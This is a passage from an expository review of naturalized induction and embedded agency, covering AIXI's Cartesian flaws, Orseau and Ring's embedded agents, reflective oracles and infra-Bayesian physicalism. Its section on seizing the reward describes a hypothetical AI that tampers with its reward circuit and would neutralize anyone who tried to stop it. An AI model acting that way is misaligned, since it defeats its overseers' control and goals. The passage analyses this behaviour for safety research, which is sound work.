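Xia also proposes deleting every hypothesis in which rewards continue after clear signs of imminent death. Nobody knows how to specify those signs, short of listing every sequence of webcam images that might come just before a fatal accident. Another of Xia's ideas is to start AIXI off in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if it loses its body. Bensinger objects that if hell is terrible enough to stop AIXI from ever testing this belief, AIXI may come to fear harmless activities too. If AIXI does test it, it will work out that the humans put it in a special chamber for a while, and that this has nothing to do with anvils.

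V_V, a commenter on Bensinger's post *Bridge Collapse*, thought that much of the trouble had nothing to do with Cartesianism. V_V distinguished the problem of learning by trial and error when some mistakes are permanent from the problem of making decisions when actions may change the agent. Reinforcement learning researchers already know the first problem well, and the early AIXI papers avoid it by assuming that the agent can always recover. V_V doubted that it has a general solution, since a learner needs either supervision or built-in knowledge of its surroundings. People, for example, don't have to cut off a finger to learn that they shouldn't. V_V considered the second problem easier.

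Bensinger's reply distinguishes ignorance from bias. Every learner makes some mistakes because it has seen too little, and no design can prevent them all. AIXI is supposed to make only mistakes of this kind, which is why its admirers treat it as an ideal. Bensinger argues that a physical AIXI would also make mistakes because of its prior, and that it might never correct them by itself. Its growing belief in its own survival is a good example, but the anvil story isn't, because a newborn naturalized agent might drop the anvil too. As evidence that something better is possible, Bensinger points out that people don't drop anvils on their heads. One commenter replied that their own children would have done the equivalent long ago without constant supervision. Human caution may come more from pain, instinct and parents than from a sound view of the self.

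Xia's appeal to AIXI's optimality is no stronger. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from a policy of walking straight off the cliff.

### Seizing the reward

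Bensinger's second symptom is preference solipsism, which means having final goals that concern only one's own inputs or internal states. Suppose AIXItl has avoided accidents, learned a good deal about its hardware, and found a circuit that registers its rewards. The circuit's state predicts reward at least as well as anything in the outside world does, and predicts it better in any case AIXItl can find where the two differ. Tampering with the circuit is then a more reliable way to get reward than doing what the humans want. AIXItl makes no mistake by its own standards, since it seeks only reward. In the dialogue, Bensinger adds that it would also have a reason to neutralize anyone who tried to stop it.

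The first specialist agreed that AIXI might do this, and compared it to people taking drugs. The specialist expected designers to keep control at first, as adults do with children, by punishing dangerous exploration and sometimes by deceiving AIXI. These strategies could in principle work indefinitely, but might be very hard to keep up for long. On this point, the two sides agree almost entirely about AIXI's goals but disagree about how long humans could stay in control.

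The problem is AIXI's goal, which designers can change without giving up Solomonoff induction. Alex Mennen designed a variant of AIXI that has preferences about the environment program itself. In the *Bridge Collapse* comments, Bensinger cited it as a Cartesian agent that cares about its environment, and agreed that a Cartesian agent could want real paperclips and not just the experience of seeing them. But he worried that such an agent might tamper with its camera, believing this was a godlike way of creating paperclips. He did not derive this from Mennen's design, and said he couldn't formally predict the mistakes Cartesian agents would make.

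### Damage and upgrades

The third symptom, failure to self-improve, comes closest to the original charge. Bensinger argues that AIXI will treat the computer it runs on as just another object in its environment. It may learn everything about the computer's physics and still not infer that a faster chip would help it think better, or that taking the computer apart for spare parts would stop it from thinking.

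The first specialist argued that AIXI can already represent tampering of this kind. Suppose that, after step 718, action a₁ has the effect that a₂ used to have, so AIXI tries to move its left arm and sees its right arm move. An environment that switches the two actions at step 718 is computable, so it has been among AIXI's hypotheses from the start. The same is true of any computable change to its sensors. If the change is uncomputable, the specialist wrote, "everyone is screwed". A commenter under the dialogue extended the argument to changes in AIXI's reasoning. Some environment programs ignore AIXI's choices after a certain point and hand control of the robot to a subroutine that behaves as the real hardware would. If AIXI's last effective action damages that subroutine, the program predicts low rewards.

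These replies show that AIXI can represent how brain damage would affect its observations and rewards, but it still can't represent the damaged hardware as itself. Whether that matters depends on how much weight AIXI gives to the right programs, and Bensinger's argument on this point again relies on simplicity. Xia proposes that AIXI could defer to a program that simulates a naturalistic reasoner, such as Bensinger. Bensinger answers that the program would first have to predict AIXI's input better than its rivals, and that for every such program a simpler one will fit the same past and then make non-naturalistic predictions. This answer has the same weakness as the halting argument, because a program that follows ordinary physics throughout may be simpler than one that makes an exception for AIXI's chip.

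Another commenter described how AIXI might come to value its hardware. It discovers a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own. It makes a trivial change to BRAIN and finds that the robot it controls no longer does quite what it chose. It concludes that its choices affect the world only through BRAIN, so it starts protecting and upgrading BRAIN. Bensinger called this scenario reasonable, but added that AIXI would always see BRAIN as a tool, and that people experiment less carefully on a useful toy than on themselves. The commenter replied that the risk of losing all influence over its future input would be reason enough for AIXI to be careful. This exchange largely undermines the claim that AIXI can't see any point in upgrades. Bensinger can still argue that AIXI will be bad at predicting the effects of upgrades unlike any it has tried.

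Hutter seems to expect something similar. A reader who had discussed the anvil problem with him reported that he thinks it won't matter in practice, because an agent will build a model of itself by watching itself act. Just as a person writing on paper can see both the words and the hand holding the pen, AIXI would form a model of its hardware from what its camera shows, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions.

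That exception matters because it is the part of the hardware that the anvil threatens most. AIXI's usual definition takes the record of its past actions as given. If engineers make it act foolishly by interfering with its chip, it treats the foolish actions as free choices and learns nothing about the chip. A modified AIXI could recalculate what it *would* have chosen and compare this with what the camera shows. Careful, harmless tampering might then teach it that events in the chip can override its choices, and it would see the anvil as a permanent override. Xia's suggestion of holding a magnet to a fuse, so that AIXI can see its right arm slow down, would work better on this version than on the original.

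### Predicting actions along with percepts

A more direct way to remove the barrier is to let the agent predict its own actions by the same laws as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. It uses a Solomonoff-style prior over the whole sequence of actions and percepts, whereas ordinary AIXI predicts only the percepts and takes the actions as given. Researchers usually assumed this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter say nobody had proved it.

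One test of joint AIXI uses the simplest possible environment, which returns each of the agent's bits unchanged, as Everett does under one of Alice's four hypotheses. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next percept will copy its last action. These sequences are uncomputable, and the proof assumes that an adversary picks them. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so it is still an open question whether it would behave well in reasonable environments.

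Wyeth and Hutter also showed that rescaling the prior, so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols always add up to 1, solves the problem for every deterministic computable environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. But rescaling removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as the chance of death. The agent would then need another way to represent its own death, such as an explicit death state.

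## From naturalized induction to embedded agency

Joint AIXI still exchanges actions and percepts with an environment. About a year before Bensinger's first post, Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, defined an agent without this exchange, because the environment itself computes the agent. They worried, much as in the anvil problem, that an agent unaware that outside events could alter its computer or memory "may tend toward highly risky behaviors".

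### An agent that its environment computes

Orseau and Ring removed the barrier in two steps. The first step moves the agent's program and memory into the environment. At each time step, the agent proposes its own next program, and the environment determines what that program becomes. The environment may leave the proposal unchanged, write new data into it or destroy it. The agent no longer needs separate channels for sensing and acting, but an infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs its program. The second step removes this computer, so the program runs by the environment's laws, at whatever speed they allow.

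Let π₁ be the agent's initial bits and πₜ the bits in its part of the environment at time t. The utility function u gives each history a value between 0 and 1, γₜ is the weight of time t, and ρ gives the probabilities of what the environment does next. The expected future value of a history is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · (γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)), summed over every possible πₜ.

The best agent is the π₁ of at most l bits with the highest V(π₁). AIXI's equation has a "max" for every future cycle, but Orseau and Ring maximize only once, over the initial bits, and the programmers make that choice. After that, the laws of the environment determine everything, including whether the agent survives.

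One of their examples uses the Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose cells are either live or dead. The agent starts as a small square of cells. The utility is 1 while a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", persists, and 0 afterwards. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid and can destroy the heart, so the best initial square may have to detect and dodge them. This agent does not have preference solipsism, because its goal concerns the heart itself rather than any signal the agent receives.

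The definition specifies which agent a programmer should want, but not how an agent should learn. In a footnote to a later report, MIRI's Nate Soares objected that ρ already has to describe the programmers' beliefs about the world, and that the definition therefore explains little about naturalized induction. Orseau and Ring also avoid the question of how an agent should reason about itself by ranking all possible programs by their value. The highest-ranked program will handle self-reference as well as its environment requires.

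MIRI knew this line of work before Bensinger wrote. MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), a September interview, covers Ring and Orseau's earlier result that some idealized agents would maximize reward by seizing control of their inputs. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced a working paper in which Benya Fallenstein and Soares built on the space-time framework. They found that an agent that treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the world may put off an important task forever, because it can always prove that a later version will do it. Orseau and Ring's influence on MIRI is therefore documented, but their paper has no counterpart to bridge hypotheses.

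### Soares's games

Soares turned Bensinger's complaint into games that an agent can win or lose. In *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, a 2014 LessWrong post, a robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1 and meets another robot, Omega, with cargo worth $100. Omega will trade only if the first eight registers of Rob's memory show plainly that Rob is about to drop its cargo and do nothing else. A short hard-coded program wins this game. AIXItl never wins, however long it trains, because it controls only the register that holds its output, and Omega also inspects the registers that hold its program.

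A commenter replied that the failure depends on the wiring. Engineers could treat each of AIXItl's outputs as a new program for Rob, save a backup of AIXItl, run the new program and then restore the backup. AIXItl could then rewrite Rob's registers, although it would have no control over the backup and still wouldn't understand that it might die. Soares had already acknowledged that some variant of AIXItl might win. He called his doubts about Solomonoff induction a "priors problem" and not an "induction problem", because updating by Bayes' rule is fine but the prior may be wrong.

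Another critic had long maintained that Solomonoff induction could learn everything about AIXI's robot body, and tried to prove it by describing a program that simulated the robot's physics up to the wires coming from its camera. But the program took the voltage on the robot's output wires from AIXI's choice of action instead of from the simulated chip, which left a gap in the chain of physical causes between the robot's inputs and its outputs. "Found the Cartesian boundary!" the critic wrote, and conceded the point. The critic later read Hutter more closely and was again unsure whether AIXI's definition requires this gap.

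### Two problems without a formal statement

Bensinger had described what goes wrong with Cartesian agents. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, asked what a precise statement of the problem would have to contain. He began by restating Solomonoff's theory as a contest between predictors. If M is an environment program and A a predictor, A's score on M is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that A gave to the bits M actually printed. The overall score weights each environment by its simplicity:

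SI(A) = Σ 2^(−⟨M⟩) · S_M(A), summed over every program M,

where ⟨M⟩ is the length of M in bits and S_M(A) is A's score on M. Solomonoff induction is the ideal solution to this contest. A contest for agents inside their environments would need three similar ingredients, and Soares found none of them available.

| Ingredient | Solomonoff's choice | Difficulty for an agent inside its environment |
|---|---|---|
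| Possible environments | Every program | Almost none of them contain the agent, and nobody has defined what it means for a program to contain an algorithm |
| Score in one environment | Accuracy about the next bit | The agent may build new sensors or make the world easier to predict, and the world may alter the agent |
| Weight of each environment | Halves with each bit of length | The right set of "possible realities" may not be the set of programs, so simplicity may need a new measure |

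Limiting Solomonoff induction to programs up to a certain length and running time doesn't help. Like AIXItl, the resulting predictor is too big to be one of its own hypotheses, and so is any world that contains it. It therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence. Soares concluded that the agent must reason about environments it cannot compute, which requires the theory of logical uncertainty that Wei Dai had hoped would solve the problem.

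The second problem is about acting. Hutter's version scores an agent by its total reward across all environments, weighted by simplicity. Soares's counterexample is a box of ten prizes. An agent can take one prize, or it can crack the box open with a very large computation and take all ten. But the box contains a thermometer, and too much heat from the agent destroys the prizes. Hutter's framework treats an agent as a function from observations to actions. Two programs that compute the same function get the same score, even if one runs hot and the other stays cool, so the framework can't represent this game. A better scoring method would have to locate the agent in the environment and determine what it could have done on its hardware.

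Such a score would also have to measure what happens in the world, as Bensinger's argument about preference solipsism implies. Soares considers an agent whose goal is to create diamond, which he defines as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the agent's best model of the world is a program, there has to be a way to find the atoms in that program. If the true physics is quantum mechanics, the model may contain nothing that exactly matches the programmers' idea of an atom. Soares calls this the problem of ontology identification. UDT has the same difficulty finding paperclips in an unfamiliar physics.

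Soares's report doesn't list Bensinger among its references and states the problem without bridge hypotheses, but other documents link it to his sequence. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) make naturalized induction the first technical problem in MIRI's technical research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They cite *Building Phenomenological Bridges* for the question and refer readers to Soares's report for discussion. Bensinger lists that report as additional material on the page that collects the sequence.

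The agenda justifies such abstract work with an example from chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves. Nobody could run the full search, but practical programs grew out of the idea. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equally clear ideal for agents inside the world, and in 2014 they thought nobody had one.

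### Hypotheses that contain the agent

Part of Bensinger's complaint was that AIXI can't be among its own hypotheses. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solved this problem for agents with unlimited computing power. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does machine M output 1 with probability greater than p?", even when M itself consults the oracle. M could be programmed to query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, and then do the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random when the true probability is exactly p. In this example, it says yes half the time, so M outputs 1 half the time and neither answer is wrong. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of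 Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, then replaced the programs in Solomonoff's prior with machines that can consult such an oracle. The resulting agent is also a machine of this kind, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain it, or other agents just as powerful.

### Alexei and Emmy

MIRI later renamed this whole family of problems "embedded agency." *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a paper based on illustrated posts from 2018, compares two agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, he can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she's trying to change. She has no controller, and she is smaller than that world and made of the same parts. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant want an equally good one for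 Emmy. They divide this task into four overlapping areas.

| Area | Question | In the 2013–2014 posts | Missing from the posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | How can an agent compare actions when its choice is just another fact about the world? | The discussion of UDT | An account of what would follow from actions the agent won't take |
| Embedded world-models | How can an agent model a world that contains it and is larger than it? | The main subject | A method for agents too small to hold even one complete hypothesis |
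| Robust delegation | How can an agent trust the smarter agents that it builds or becomes? | AIXI's trouble with upgrades and its seizure of the reward | A theory of trust between an agent and its successors |
| Subsystem alignment | How can an agent keep its own parts from working against it? | Only Xia's idea that AIXI might defer to a program that simulates a reasoner | The possibility that such a program has goals of its own |

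The gap in decision theory matters most for Bensinger's proposal, because it arises as soon as an agent treats itself as part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. It knows its own source code. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so would bring more than taking the $10, and otherwise it takes the $10. Suppose there is a proof of the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing." The agent will find the proof and take the $5, which makes both halves of the statement true. The second half is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic "if A then B" holds whenever A is false.

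The agent can follow this reasoning too, so it can prove that P is true if P has a proof. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any statement with this property has a proof. Given enough time, the agent will find the proof of P and take the $5. AIXI never makes this mistake, because it treats its action as an input from outside the world. An agent with bridge hypotheses about its own decisions would lose that protection, and the 2013–2014 posts don't propose a replacement.

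An agent faces a similar obstacle in trusting its successors. A sufficiently strong, consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. An agent that acts only on proofs therefore has trouble justifying trust in a successor that reasons the same way, even if the successor is just a faster copy.

Demski and Garrabrant cite Bensinger and credit him with the "bridging hypothesis," which connects an agent's knowledge of itself to its hypotheses about the universe. They aren't sure this is the right structure, and remark that babies don't seem to learn this way. They also borrow the philosopher Thomas Nagel's objection that each physical hypothesis describes the world as if from outside, which is an odd way for somebody inside it to think. Naturalized induction, which had once headed the list of problems, is one of seven they place under embedded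 world-models. They describe their four areas as largely a reorganization of the problems in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, so an unbroken chain of citations connects Bensinger's first post to embedded agency.

### Deriving the bridge

In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism as a formal theory of naturalized induction. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might see, but an infra-Bayesian one can leave some of it open. The AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) gives the example of a sequence with one new bit each day, where a hypothesis may describe only the even-numbered bits. Formally, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one. This helps an agent that is smaller than the world, because a hypothesis can be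 true without describing the whole world.

In the physicalist version, each hypothesis jointly describes the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs, which are mathematical facts that the agent may not know. Different hypotheses can use different kinds of physical state. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the physical world is running.

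In a simple invented example, a program outputs 0 or 1, and the world consists of one wire. Under the first hypothesis, the wire carries whatever the program outputs. If the wire carries a 1, an output of 0 would contradict the hypothesis, so the wire's state depends on the program, and the world counts as running it. Under the second hypothesis, the wire carries a 0 whatever the program outputs. Nothing in the world depends on the program, so the world need not be running it. The agent applies the same test to its own source code and learns where it is in the world and what inputs it has received.

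This meets more of Bensinger's demands than AIXI does. The agent has no bridge axiom, can consider unfamiliar kinds of physics, and can represent its own death as a world that stops running its program. It also derives the bridge from each physical hypothesis, so it needs no separate bridge hypotheses. Slepnev had described something similar when he explained how a UDT agent could find its own hardware.

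The bridge transform leads to a strange restriction on what the agent may want. It can establish that the world runs a computation, but never that the world doesn't run it. In the second hypothesis, the world might still be running the program somewhere without any effect on the wire. An agent that hated some computation, such as a simulation of suffering, would always have to assume the worst, that the world is running it. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that running more computations never makes things worse by the agent's standards. Such an agent can't prefer an empty universe to one full of misery, though most people would want a safe AI to have that preference. Marcus Ogren addressed this limitation in a 2025 post.

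### Embedded versions of AIXI

Other researchers have stayed closer to AIXI and changed what it predicts. Joint AIXI predicts its own actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter's mixed results on it follow largely from an older paper about predicting selected bits of a sequence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, combines the same idea with reflective oracles and defines an embedded AIXI whose hypotheses are whole universes, including the agents in them.

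Their central result concerns the "grain of truth", the requirement that an agent give some probability to what is actually the case. Ordinary AIXI does not meet this requirement when it interacts with another AIXI, since no program computes either of them. Meulemans and colleagues proved that if several embedded AIXIs and their shared environment all run on machines with access to the same reflective oracle, each agent's hypotheses include the universe they form together. The agents also converge to an equilibrium in which each acts well given its beliefs. A second version of the agent, which uses a different class of hypotheses and looks further ahead and calculates more precisely over time, also gives some probability to the truth.

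*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter and others, narrows the gap between oracles, which sound even less realistic than AIXI, and what programs can compute. For every computable game, there is a class of strategies that satisfies the grain-of-truth requirement and that programs can compute in the limit. This means that a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has settled. Even when the players don't know the rules of the game, some of these strategies come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

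These agents can consider worlds that contain agents like themselves, which Bensinger had asked for. But they still receive percepts and send actions in a fixed format, so the results don't cover an agent that gains a new kind of sensor or whose chip melts. The results also don't settle which agent in the world an agent should take itself to be. If a universe contains two embedded AIXIs with the same experiences so far, each has to divide its belief between being the first and being the second. The proportions depend on how many extra bits it takes to specify the second agent instead of the first. That number is the length of a bridge, and it varies with the choice of universal machine.
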